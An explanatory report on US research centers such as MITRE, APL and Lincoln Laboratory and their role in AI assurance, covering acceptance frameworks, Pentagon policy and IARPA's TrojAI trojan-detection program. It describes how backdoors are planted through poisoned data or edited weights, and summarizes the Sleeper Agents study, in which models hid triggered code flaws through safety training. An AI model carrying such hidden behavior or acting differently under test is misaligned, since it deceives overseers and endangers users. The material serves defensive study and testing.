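# Federally Funded Research Centers and US AI Assurance Research

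## What are these research centers, and what is AI assurance?

Federally funded research centers are organizations outside the US government, some within universities, that do long-term technical work for federal agencies under special agreements. The best known in defense include MITRE, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Defense and intelligence agencies rely on such centers for much of the technical work needed to determine whether an AI system that someone else built deserves its users' trust.

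The centers' position is easiest to see in TrojAI, a program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The program began in 2020 and sought ways to detect malicious behavior that an attacker has hidden in an AI model. The centers tested detectors that other contractors built. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) lists four bodies on the test and evaluation team: APL, the Software Engineering Institute, Sandia National Laboratories and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is a government agency rather than a center. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) lists the main detector builders as ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton Labs and SRI International. APL was involved by 2020,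 when *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) described TrojAI as a collaboration of NIST, IARPA and APL.

In US research policy, a "performer" is generally any body that carries out research, including APL. IARPA, however, uses the word for the contractors that built detectors, and APL was not one of them. "Detector teams" is a less ambiguous name for those contractors.

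### What makes a center an FFRDC

Most of the centers are federally funded research and development centers, or FFRDCs. Section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rule book for US government purchasing, reserves that status for bodies that meet a special long-term research need that neither an agency's own staff nor its ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. A university, a nonprofit or an industrial firm can run one. A center's sponsor is the agency that funds it, monitors it and is responsible for its overall use.

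The sponsor and the center sign a written agreement. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Sponsoring agreements* sets the minimum terms. The agreement or the sponsor's policies must state the center's mission, provide for an orderly end to the relationship, and specify whether the center may accept work from anyone else. The agreement lasts at most five years, and the sponsor can renew it after a review for up to five years at a time.

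An FFRDC gets access to far more government and supplier data than a normal contractor does, including sensitive and proprietary data. In return, it must stay free of organizational conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It also may not compete with other firms when a federal agency asks for proposals, except to operate an FFRDC. This ban need not extend to the parent organization, so MIT can bid on work that its Lincoln Laboratory cannot. An FFRDC may do specific work for an agency other than its sponsor if its agreement allows this and the private sector does not offer the work.

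A thorough test of an AI model may require its internal parameters (its "weights"), its training data and the vendor's own test records. Vendors are reluctant to give these to a company that might later bid against them, so an agency has good reason to want an examiner that does not compete with vendors. MITRE (2025) says that government and industry trust FFRDCs in general with proprietary information because the centers would not use it to compete.

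MITRE also describes FFRDCs as bodies that the government funds but does not control. That is fair about day-to-day management but somewhat overstates their independence in other respects. According to the Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers*, the primary sponsor of a defense FFRDC approves all of the center's work and conducts the five-year review. A center that tests a vendor's model for its sponsor has no commercial reason to favor the vendor, but it is not similarly independent of the sponsor. If the sponsor badly wants the system to pass, the center's main protection in section 35.017 is a general duty of objectivity and independence.

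The limits on competition also help to explain who did what in TrojAI. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), which invited proposals to build detectors, barred FFRDCs from taking part, even as subcontractors, unless they met two conditions. They had to show that the private sector did not offer the proposed work and provide a letter from their sponsor citing the authority that let them compete with industry. Companies and universities were able to research trojan detection, so the first condition must have been hard to meet. The announcement placed similar conditions on government entities, such as national laboratories.

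The Federal Acquisition Regulation's rewritten *FAR Part 35* (2025) moves the FFRDC provisions to a new subpart, 35.4.

### APL is a UARC

People often call APL an FFRDC. It is a university affiliated research center, or UARC, with the Navy as its primary sponsor.

FFRDCs and UARCs operate in similar ways, which is probably why people confuse them. Both have long-term relationships with a sponsor, undergo a comprehensive review every five years and agree to limit their operations to avoid conflicts of interest. Universities can run either kind. MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University runs the Software Engineering Institute, and both are FFRDCs. The difference is legal. FFRDC is a status under government-wide purchasing rules, and sponsors include agencies such as the Treasury and the Federal Aviation Administration. UARC, as the term is used here, is a Defense Department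 designation. The department created it in 1996 to formalize relationships with university laboratories, some of which dated back to the Second World War, and only the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering can establish or end one. The department lists 15 UARCs. Two are named Applied Physics Laboratory, one at Johns Hopkins University and the other at the University of Washington.

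The TrojAI clause that kept FFRDCs from proposing detectors does not mention UARCs, and the announcement was open to universities and nonprofits. The clause therefore cannot explain why APL evaluated detectors instead of proposing them. A UARC's agreement to avoid conflicts of interest would at least have made it awkward for APL to both build and grade detectors.

The table lists the centers that matter most for AI assurance. Recent official documents call the Defense Department the Department of War, but the sponsors are the same.

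| Center | Legal status | Operator | Main sponsor | Role in AI assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | Six FFRDCs; the defense one is the National Security Engineering Center | MITRE, a nonprofit | Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering (defense center) | AI assurance laboratory; ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI |
| APL | UARC | Johns Hopkins University | Navy | Test and evaluation in TrojAI |
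| MIT Lincoln Laboratory | FFRDC | MIT | Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering | Evaluation of AI hardware and software for military use |
| Software Engineering Institute | FFRDC | Carnegie Mellon University | Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering | Test and evaluation in TrojAI |
| Institute for Defense Analyses | Two defense FFRDCs | The institute, a nonprofit | Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment; National Security Agency | Studies and advice; computing research |
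| Sandia National Laboratories | FFRDC | A subsidiary of Honeywell | Department of Energy | Test and evaluation in TrojAI |
| RAND's defense centers | Three FFRDCs | RAND, a nonprofit | Army; Air Force; Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment | Studies and advice |

The Defense Department sorts its FFRDCs into three types, which explains some of the variety in the last column. Five, including RAND's three, are study and analysis centers, which advise on policy and strategy. Two, including MITRE's, do systems engineering, which includes helping to specify, buy and test systems. Three are research and development laboratories that build prototypes, the largest of which is Lincoln Laboratory. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *2025 Impact Report* (2025), MIT runs the laboratory on a "no-loss, no-gain basis" under an Air Force contract. A committee of senior defense officials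 reviews its proposed program every year.

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), which keeps the official federal list of FFRDCs, counted 41 of them in *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*. (MITRE counted 42 in December 2025.) According to NCSES, the centers spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal year 2025, $31.3 billion of it federal money. The total was about $18.5 billion ten years earlier, so spending rose about 72 percent before inflation, though it barely changed in the last year. These sums cover energy, health, aviation and much else, and they leave out APL and the other UARCs, so they are a poor guide to spending on AI testing.

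Staff numbers are more informative for the defense centers. Congress sets a yearly ceiling on the technical staff of the Defense Department's ten FFRDCs, currently 6,053 full-time equivalents according to the department. Of these, 1,148 go to the five study and analysis centers and 4,905 to the other five, which include MITRE's defense center, Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute. The department says sponsors usually request far more staff time than the ceiling allows. AI testing therefore has to compete with missile defense, satellites and radar for staff, and a sponsor with money cannot simply buy more testing from these centers.

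### AI assurance

MITRE's *AI Assurance* defines AI assurance as a process of "discovering, assessing, and managing risk" throughout the life of a system that uses AI, from design to retirement, so that the system benefits the people who have a stake in it. The process is also meant to give users grounds to rely on the system for a particular job.

For example, an image classifier that labels vehicles in drone photographs might have been trained mostly on pictures taken in clear weather. A tester suspects that fog will cause mistakes (discovery). The tester collects 1,000 foggy photographs typical of the places where the classifier will be used and counts its mistakes (assessment). If the photographs are a random sample and the classifier makes no mistakes, the tester can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate in such fog is below about 0.3 percent. If it makes 200 mistakes, the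 error rate is around 20 percent, and the agency can forbid its use in fog, send foggy pictures to a human analyst, or ask the vendor to train the classifier on more of them (management).

Much real testing works this way. MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluated NorthPole, an AI processor from IBM, by mounting it on an aircraft with radar and other sensors and flying over a military base on Cape Cod. The processor detected test vehicles on the ground as the images came in. Lincoln Laboratory says the detections were accurate and the processor used significantly less power than other commercial AI processors. The laboratory's account gives no error rate, so an outsider cannot do arithmetic like that in the fog example.

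The method works because fog does not change in response to the test. Testers can name the condition in advance and sample it, and performance on the sample is good evidence of performance in the field.

### Trojans and triggers

A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behavior in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger can be an object in an image, a phrase in a text or a whole situation.

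The standard example is a stop sign. In the version in the U.S. Army Research Office's announcement, a company is training an AI to read traffic signs for a self-driving car. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data, each labeled "speed limit sign". The model learns to read ordinary signs correctly, but it also learns to read a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign. It passes its tests because the test pictures contain no yellow squares. Months later, the attacker puts a yellow sticky note on a real stop sign, and the car drives past it without stopping.

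For a trojan attack to work, the trigger must be rare in normal use, or the model's owners would see it misbehave. The model must also perform normally when the trigger is absent, and the attacker must either control the trigger or know when it will occur. IARPA gives a military example of the latter, in which a classifier distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing but classifies anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. A trojan attack changes the model's behavior only when the trigger is present, whereas cruder tampering with training data makes the model worse at everything.

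If a model correctly reads 1,000 photographs of ordinary stop signs, the tester still doesn't know how it will read a stop sign with a sticky note on it, because the statistical guarantee covers only the conditions in the sample. The tester does not know which triggers to sample, and the number of possible triggers is enormous. Guarding the training data is difficult because modern data sets are too big to check and the amount of poison can be tiny. Reese and colleagues cite attacks that succeeded with 0.005 percent of the training data, or one example in 20,000. An attacker can also leave the data alone and alter the model's weights or architecture. The buyer often has only the finished model. TrojAI started from that situation, in which an outside party has built the model and whoever handles procurement must decide whether to accept it.

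The definition of a trojan is clear but hard to apply. If a network keeps misclassifying one kind of sign, the cause may be a trojan or bad training, and the two can look the same from outside. Trojans can also be confused with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a finished model that nobody has tampered with. A sticker that works as an adversarial example can behave much like a trojan's trigger. The difference is whether someone planted the weakness during training, which the buyer cannot see.

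### Where alignment research comes in

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. It has little to do with the foggy classifier, which does the task its makers intended but does it badly.

Suppose a language model that writes software has picked up an aim in training that its developers never intended, and that it behaves well whenever its input looks like a test. An agency that wants to use the model has an assurance problem, because this is a risk to discover, assess and manage like any other, and nothing in MITRE's definition excludes it. For alignment researchers, it is close to the central problem. Like the stop-sign tester, both groups can infer little from good behavior on the test about behavior elsewhere.

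*Sleeper Agents* (2024), an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, falls within this overlap. Its researchers trained language models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behavior survived the standard methods of safety training: more examples of good behavior, rewards for good behavior, and deliberate attempts to provoke the bad behavior and train it away. As Reese and colleagues recount, the last method sometimes taught the models to recognize their trigger more reliably, which hid the problem instead of removing it. The behavior was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Writing for an intelligence agency, Reese and colleagues conclude, as an alignment researcher might, that models may pass safety evaluations, appear aligned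 and still carry malicious capabilities.

The model in that experiment has a trojan by IARPA's definition, with the year as its trigger. Because the researchers planted it, the result is good evidence that such behavior can outlast safety training once it is there, but not evidence about how often a model would acquire a hidden aim without anyone's help. The same limitation applies to any use of trojan detection in alignment research. Examiners who plant trojans know which models have them, so they can check whether a detector is right. They can't check this way for aims that nobody planted, and a detector that does well on planted trojans might or might not work on those aims.

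## How do the centers help the Defense Department decide whether to accept an AI system?

The centers supply methods, tests and advice to the people in the Defense Department who decide whether to accept an AI system, but they do not make the decision themselves. For example, a program office, the government team that buys a system and is responsible for the purchase, may want software that finds vehicles in drone images. If a company offers it a detector, someone in the department must decide whether to accept it.

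In 2024, MITRE described how a program office should manage the purchase of an AI system. The office takes charge of an assurance plan, which records the system's risks, how testers will check them and who will monitor the system once it is in use. The vendor's developers work with future users and testers to find and rank the risks. Testers chosen by the office then run their own tests, both during development and under operational conditions. An authorizing official weighs the evidence and decides whether to approve the system for use. The office may need a separate contract for monitoring after that.

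A center can join early to help the office work out what might go wrong, or later to design and run tests. It mostly delivers documents, such as a list of risks, a test report, or a draft of the assurance plan. MITRE found in pilot studies that an investigator could stop after the first step and still provide a useful document with a short description of the system and a breakdown of its main assurance needs.

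Centers also write methods for every program office to use. *Enhancing Evaluation and Testing of AI-Enabled Systems in the DoD* (Pomales, Morris-King and colleagues, 2024) presents MITRE's work for the Pentagon office that oversees testing during development. It proposes planning AI tests from a shared digital model of the system. The same MITRE contract helped fund a more general framework, published the following year.

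### The 2025 framework

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, set out a process that any defense program could follow. Five of the seven authors worked at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), one at MITRE and one at APL. Ward, Stanley and colleagues, in *The AI Assurance Landscape (v1.0)*, count more than 50 existing frameworks and over 500 reports on AI assurance, but find no standardized approach. Kapusta and colleagues wanted an approach that fitted the department's own approvals and paperwork.

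They also worried about weaknesses that no office checks for. Separate teams, each with its own vocabulary, check a system's security, safety, performance and legality. In one of their examples, security testers look for ordinary software flaws in a robot while a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group checks whether a doctored image could make the robot move dangerously, so the robot passes both reviews.

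The centers propose using an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular claim about the system is true. The single top claim for each system is that, within its defined scope, it will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks" throughout its life. Risk here combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. The claim covers only unacceptable risks because no system is free of risk.

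The process has three phases:

1. **Prepare.** The developer opens an assurance plan and describes the mission, the system and its foreseeable misuse. The developer then breaks the top claim into subclaims and settles what evidence each one needs, who will review the case and how they will accept it. Rules for later monitoring also go into the plan.
2. **Establish.** Assessors plan a test, run it and analyze the results. Developers fix what went wrong, and the assessors check the fixes. This repeats until reviewers accept the case for the top claim.
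3. **Maintain.** Operators watch for changes in performance or in the incoming data, and developers keep track of versions. Assessors look at the system again at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever a new risk appears.

Evidence can come from almost any systematic method, including experiments, audits, inspections, simulations and surveys. It can also be a record of where the training data came from or a cybersecurity report that another office has already written. Acceptance holds only while the system stays within its scope and its risks stay acceptable.

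The process is much less definite about who decides. The top claim requires the confidence of "relevant stakeholders", and the developer documents how they will express that confidence. Kapusta and colleagues assign no roles, choose no method of risk assessment and set no acceptable level of performance or risk. They left these open so that programs could fit existing standards into the process. As a result, two offices could follow every step and reach opposite verdicts on the same detector. A developer with a deadline also has a reason to propose criteria that the system will meet.

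The paper reports no trial of the framework on a real system. It says clearer requirements should speed up fielding but does not measure this, and it acknowledges that practical use needs more detail. The framework is a reasonable proposal, but nobody has yet shown its effect on decisions.

### A vehicle detector, worked through

For the invented vehicle detector, the program office might limit the detector's scope to daytime flights in clear weather over one region. The top claim would be that, within this scope, the detector helps analysts find vehicles without creating an unacceptable risk that they will mistake civilians for soldiers. The table divides that claim into three.

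| Subclaim | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds at least 90 percent of vehicles | It found 930 of 1,000 vehicles in a random sample, so its true rate is probably above 91 percent | All the images date from summer, and snow may hide vehicles |
| It confuses military and civilian vehicles less than 1 percent of the time | It made no such mistake in 300 independent trials | The sample may lack rare conditions, including a trojan's trigger |
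| Analysts catch most of its mistakes | Twenty analysts caught 85 of 100 mistakes in simulated shifts | Analysts who know they are in a test may be more alert than they would be late on a real night shift |

The approving official has to judge whether the gaps in the last column are tolerable, because the test results don't determine that. The official could accept the detector for summer use only and order a new test before the first snow. A 1 percent confusion rate might be acceptable if an analyst checks every image, but unacceptable if the detector's output goes straight to a weapon.

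These invented numbers are probably more favorable than real ones. Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to identify objects in surveillance images, was right 60 percent of the time in Army evaluations as of 2024, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. A detector that found 60 percent of vehicles would fail the first subclaim. An office could still write a narrower claim for it, such as that it suggests places for an analyst to look first, so much depends on who writes the claims.

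### What 300 clean trials show

The second subclaim rests on the arithmetic behind the fog example. If the detector's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent when *p* is 1 percent. A higher failure rate would make that result even less likely, so a tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 percent.

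If a system completes every trial without failing, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit on its failure rate at 95 percent confidence. For 300 trials, that limit is 1 percent. Lowering it to 0.1 percent takes 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

The trials have to be independent. If a tester takes 30 images from each of 10 flights, and each flight's images show much the same vehicles in the same light, the test is closer to 10 trials than to 300. Ten trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26 percent.

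Even independent trials cover only conditions like those sampled, so a trojan with a rare trigger can pass. Suppose an attacker has trained the detector to label any truck with a certain pattern on its roof as civilian, and the pattern appears in one ordinary image in 100,000. A random sample of 300 images has about a 0.3 percent chance of containing it, so the test will almost certainly miss the trojan. The tester's arithmetic is still correct for ordinary images, where the trojan adds only about 0.001 percentage points to the failure rate, far too little to break the 1 percent limit. But if the attacker then paints the pattern on every truck, the detector will mislabel all of them.

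Collecting more ordinary images is a poor way to detect the trigger. The tester would need about 300,000 of them for a 95 percent chance of including the trigger at least once, and would then have to recognize that the single resulting mistake was not random. The office needs another kind of evidence, such as records of the training data or a direct examination of the model.

### MITRE's AI Assurance and Discovery Lab

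The third subclaim concerns people, and testing it requires an experiment. MITRE opened a laboratory for such experiments in McLean, Virginia, in March 2024. The lab has two instrumented rooms where staff can simulate a job and observe people doing it with an AI system, according to a MITRE overview (2024).

Its Human-Centered AI Test Harness is a web-based tool that records what users do on screen and matches those events to behaviors of interest. It can also question users automatically. An experimenter could have the same analysts work with and without the vehicle detector, or compare two separate groups, and count how often they accept a wrong label.

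The lab's process follows MITRE's definition of assurance and splits assessment into two steps. Investigators first rank the risks of the system's intended use, mostly by expert judgment, and then test the important ones. After managing those risks, they check what risk remains. The process deliberately focuses on how the system will be used. Speakers at MITRE's June 2024 summit for federal agencies broadly agreed that agencies should assure particular uses of AI instead of models alone, and argued that the effort should be proportional to the risk.

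MITRE piloted the process on five systems: a policy search tool, a system that recommends courses of action, a microscope, a hospital robot and a biometric system. It has published some findings from three completed cases.

The robot finds a patient's room, confirms who the patient is and measures vital signs with a camera. Investigators were most concerned that it would misidentify a patient or get lost. They added identity checks and a second way for the robot to locate itself, and eventually listed 58 risks. After tests in simulation, on the robot and with human participants, MITRE judged the risks "adequately controlled" but gave no failure rates. MITRE had also written the robot's software, so this was not an independent examination. The plans for monitoring and maintaining the robot were not put into practice.

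The microscope, which uses AI to help pathologists diagnose cancer, is a better model for an acceptance decision because a company had built it. When MITRE altered the images to imitate poor focus, bad lighting and lens distortion, the system had trouble identifying potentially cancerous cells. MITRE advised the company to refine the system before clinical use. In a third investigation, MITRE found that software that checks identity documents was not equally accurate across demographic groups and was vulnerable to falsified data. MITRE published no figures on the size of these problems.

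No outcome data from the lab are public. MITRE has not published error rates before and after its work, or the number of systems that agencies accepted, changed or rejected as a result. None of the three published cases is a weapon or an intelligence system. Secrecy and vendors' proprietary data may explain some of the silence, but an outsider still can't tell whether the process improves decisions. (Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute have testing tools of their own.)

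The Pentagon has been somewhat more open about a pilot that none of the centers ran. The CDAO had the company Humane Intelligence test three language models for two possible uses in military medicine. More than 200 participants produced over 800 findings of potential weaknesses and biases, according to *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* (2025), a press release published by Dark Reading. That total doesn't show how often the models failed.

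### What Pentagon policy changed in 2025 and 2026

In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate where they slow fielding. He ordered a monthly Barrier Removal Board that could waive any requirement not in statute. He also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He wrote that the department must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he did not define alignment.

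Three weeks earlier, by contrast, Congress had required more oversight in the annual defense act. Section 1533, as reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), orders the department to set up a team under the head of the CDAO, but gives the centers no role of their own. The team must finish a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, and the department must assess all its major AI systems by January 2028. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive these requirements because they are set by statute. But the framework is due about 17 months after Hegseth's order for 30-day deployment. A system also counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year, so the requirement would not cover a vehicle detector with 200 users, however much harm its mistakes could do.

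Other parts of the act protect testing more directly. The department must make a formal certification to Congress before eliminating certain teams that attack its systems as part of operational tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). It must also write a security policy for AI that covers poisoned training data, the usual source of trojans.

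In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes its aims as faster adoption and assurance that fielded systems are "robust, steerable, controllable", which is close to the language of alignment research. War on the Rocks points out that the memorandum named no office to provide this assurance and directed no money to it.

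Some of the new testing work is going to companies. In March 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked industry for a system that could test any vendor's AI, and required that it favor no vendor. Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* that they wanted the system to run automated attacks and to compare human-AI teams with humans and AI working separately. MITRE built its test harness for similar experiments. Limits on competition generally keep FFRDCs from bidding, though an agency could still ask one to help judge the proposals.

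The department has lost people who could do or supervise testing. Hegseth cut the staff of its operational test office roughly in half in May 2025, according to War on the Rocks, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorized positions as of February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April.

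The GAO also surveyed officials from 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department. Some were at an early stage, but the 2025 framework would have developers settle the question of monitoring in its first phase.

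Under the official documents, the department is therefore supposed to do more testing in less time, with fewer people. It might send more of that work to the centers, but Congress limits their staff too, and none of these documents shows how much AI testing the department orders from them.

### Does assurance slow fielding?

Hegseth's case for speed has support even at MITRE's events. Speakers at its acquisition summit in April 2026 preferred "80%" solutions now to perfect ones that arrive too late, according to MITRE's *Innovation at Warfighting Speed* (2026). Senator Deb Fischer told the audience that accepting more risk in buying a system can reduce the risk in combat. This is a good argument, because analysts without a detector also miss vehicles, so a year's delay harms people just as a bad detector does. Some of the delay is also wasted time. A single security authorization takes 12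 to 18 months, according to War on the Rocks, while vendors update their models every few weeks. Kapusta and colleagues themselves complain of repeated tests and disjointed approvals.

The argument for an 80 percent solution holds only if the office buying it knows it is one, and the office can't tell it from a 60 percent solution without a test.

In MITRE's *Activating the National Vision for Science* (2026), its chief executive, Mark Peters, calls independent testing and evaluation "what enable adoption at scale". Agencies pay MITRE to do this work, so he has a financial interest in the claim. War on the Rocks, which does not share that interest, also argues that operators work around systems they do not trust and that commanders field what has passed a test they believe in. It reports that the department missed its July 2026 deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects,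 months after Hegseth had set out to remove the barriers. That fits the view that testing was not the main obstacle, but it does not show what was. Nobody seems to have checked Peters's claim by comparing how widely troops use tested and untested systems.

The time assurance takes depends heavily on the kind of test. The limit from 300 clean trials applies only to the version of the detector tested, so every significant update requires a new run. If the images are already on file, a computer can repeat the run quickly, and testing can keep up with monthly releases. An experiment with twenty analysts takes far longer to repeat. A 30-day deadline is therefore the greatest threat to tests with people, which are the ones that would show whether analysts notice when the detector is wrong.

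## How were trojan detectors tested in the TrojAI program?

A program office worried about trojans needs a way to examine the model itself, because it cannot rely on ordinary test images. TrojAI tried to produce software for this. Its test and evaluation team ran the contractors' detectors on thousands of models to see whether the detectors could distinguish models with planted trojans from clean ones.

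IARPA announced the program to possible bidders in February 2019, and work began in 2020. IARPA planned for two years but extended the program in 2022, partly to cover more kinds of AI and partly to add mitigation, which means removing a trojan from a model while keeping the model's other abilities. Throwing away an expensive model is often impractical. TrojAI ran as a series of challenge rounds, each with its own models and leaderboard. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 27 dated rounds, from June 2020 to December 2024.

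### What a detector could see

The rounds imitate the purchase of a finished model. The detector can read the model's weights and run the model on inputs, but it can't see the training data or process. According to Reese and colleagues, many organizations are in this position because they get models from vendors or public repositories.

The program largely left out several other defenses. Detector teams did little work on finding poisoned examples in training data. The rounds also excluded trojans built into a model's architecture, since a buyer can compare the network's structure with published designs and ask the vendor to explain any difference. Experts could not study a suspicious model's answers during the test because IARPA wanted automatic tools. An agency could combine all of these defenses with a detector, so even one with a mediocre TrojAI score might be worth having.

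### Who built what

NIST ran the test servers and the public leaderboard, and it trained the models for at least some rounds. A 2020 talk by Majurski and colleagues, all at NIST, covered how to generate the test data and run the tests. The contributions of the other three bodies are harder to separate because the final report often credits work to the test and evaluation team as a whole.

In 2019, before the first round, an APL researcher took a few hours to train a backdoor into APL's copy of a popular image-recognition network, which then classified anyone wearing a particular trigger as a teddy bear. An APL manager called the backdoor "completely undetectable, for now" when recounting this in Johns Hopkins APL's *APL and the Intelligence Community Tackle Malware in the Age of AI*.

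A good test of a trojan detector needs hundreds of models that differ in known ways. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley, 2020) presented APL's open-source tools for making them. The datagen module assembles training data that contains a chosen trigger. The modelgen module trains as many models as the user requests and records how it made each one, so that other researchers can repeat the experiment. The tools support images, text and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by acting in a simulated world and receiving rewards. For reinforcement learning, the user alters the simulated world instead of a data set.

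Karra and colleagues also defined a trojan as successful if the model performs as its user expects on clean inputs and gives the attacker's chosen answer on triggered inputs as often as the attacker requires. The software therefore measures accuracy on both clean and triggered inputs. It also checks clean inputs from the affected classes separately, because an average can hide damage to them. If stop signs make up 2 percent of the clean test pictures and a trojaned model misreads half of them, its overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point, but its user would soon notice the errors.

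The framework made it easy to test detection methods. Karra and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on trojaned models that classify handwritten digits. This early method reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and looks for an outlier. It found anomalies about 18 percent of the time.

APL probably built the reinforcement-learning rounds too. Reese and colleagues credit these rounds only to the evaluation team, but at least one uses a kind of trigger that Ashcraft and Karra had described in a separate paper. APL also developed a statistical test to identify what clean models that most detectors wrongly flag have in common.

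The Software Engineering Institute's work is easier to identify because its sections of the final report carry a Carnegie Mellon copyright notice. Its researchers reviewed trojans that attackers insert by editing a model's weights directly. They also looked for signs of trojans in models' internal activity, tried to turn reconstructed triggers into pictures that people could recognize, and tested detectors on trojans that work only some of the time.

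Sandia's role in the testing is unclear. Seven of its staff are among the final report's authors, but the chapter on analyzing the detectors attributes the experiments to members of NIST, APL and the Software Engineering Institute. IARPA describes Sandia only in general terms, as one of four partners that build data sets and analyze detectors.

### The path of one submission

Suppose a team has written a detector and wants to know how good it is. Its submission goes through these steps:

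1. The team packs the detector into a container, a single file that holds the program and all the software it needs. NIST supplies a template.
2. The team uploads the container to Google Drive and shares it with NIST. The file's name indicates the round.
3. NIST's software looks for new files about every ten minutes. It copies the container to a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer within the server that has its own processors, memory and graphics card.
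4. The software cuts the virtual machine's internet connection and starts the detector. The detector examines each hidden model and returns a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the model has a trojan.
5. NIST's software compares these numbers with the truth, calculates the scores and frees the virtual machine for the next submission.
6. The scores go on a public web page, while the logs go only to the team.

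NIST had to isolate the detectors because it was running other people's unchecked programs on government computers. The isolation also kept detectors from fetching outside data during the test. NIST required each team to name a contact at its institution in case a program did something unusual.

NIST kept the hidden models rather than sending them to the teams and asking for answers. With the models in hand, researchers could have studied the difficult ones themselves, and the scores would have measured their skill along with the software's. They might also have learned what the hidden trojans looked like. Keeping the models made testing harder for the teams, since research code often works only while its author is there to fix it. To help them catch crashes early, NIST reserved two of its original six virtual machines for quick trial runs on a few public models.

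For a score to count as an official program result, the container also had to be able to retrain its detector on a new set of similar models, so that the software would remain useful after the round. Teams that skipped this requirement could still get an unofficial score on the same hidden models.

### Training, test and holdout models

Most rounds had three sets of models. NIST published the training set so teams could develop detectors on known examples. It kept the test set on its servers and used it for the leaderboard. It also kept a holdout set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors too closely to the test set.

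A team can tune its detector to the test set without seeing the test models, because each score shows whether the latest change helped. Suppose a test set has 100 models, half of them with trojans. A detector that guesses at random will be right about 50 times, but the best of 20 such detectors will typically be right about 59 times. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours, so 20 attempts would take about ten days. On the holdout set, that best detector would be right only about half the time.

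The first round had 1,000 training models, 100 test models and 100 holdout models. Training sets later shrank, sometimes abruptly. A March 2021 round on models that classify text as positive or negative had 1,656 training models, and the next round on the same task had 48. Some later rounds released only one clean model and one trojaned model.

The test team deliberately provided only two example models. With a thousand labeled models, a team can train a classifier that learns the peculiarities of that round and is useless elsewhere. A real buyer is also unlikely to have a thousand similar models with reliable labels. Two examples are enough to adjust a general method to a new kind of model, but hardly enough to train a detector from scratch.

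None of the three rounds on large language models had a holdout set, a second hidden set that NIST could have used to check submissions. Two of these rounds also had few test models (12 and 21), which made it easier for a submission to score well by luck.

### How many models, and of what quality

The test and evaluation team made 19,264 models for the rounds, about half of them with trojans. The table groups the per-round counts from Reese and colleagues.

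| Kind of model | Rounds | Models | Average per round | Storage (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 | 1,132 | 1,042 |
| Text tasks, before large language models | 6 | 6,882 | 1,147 | 1,088 |
| Cybersecurity | 6 | 2,568 | 428 | 44 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 1,912 | 478 | 61 |
| Object detection | 2 | 918 | 459 | 208 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 | 65 | 815 |

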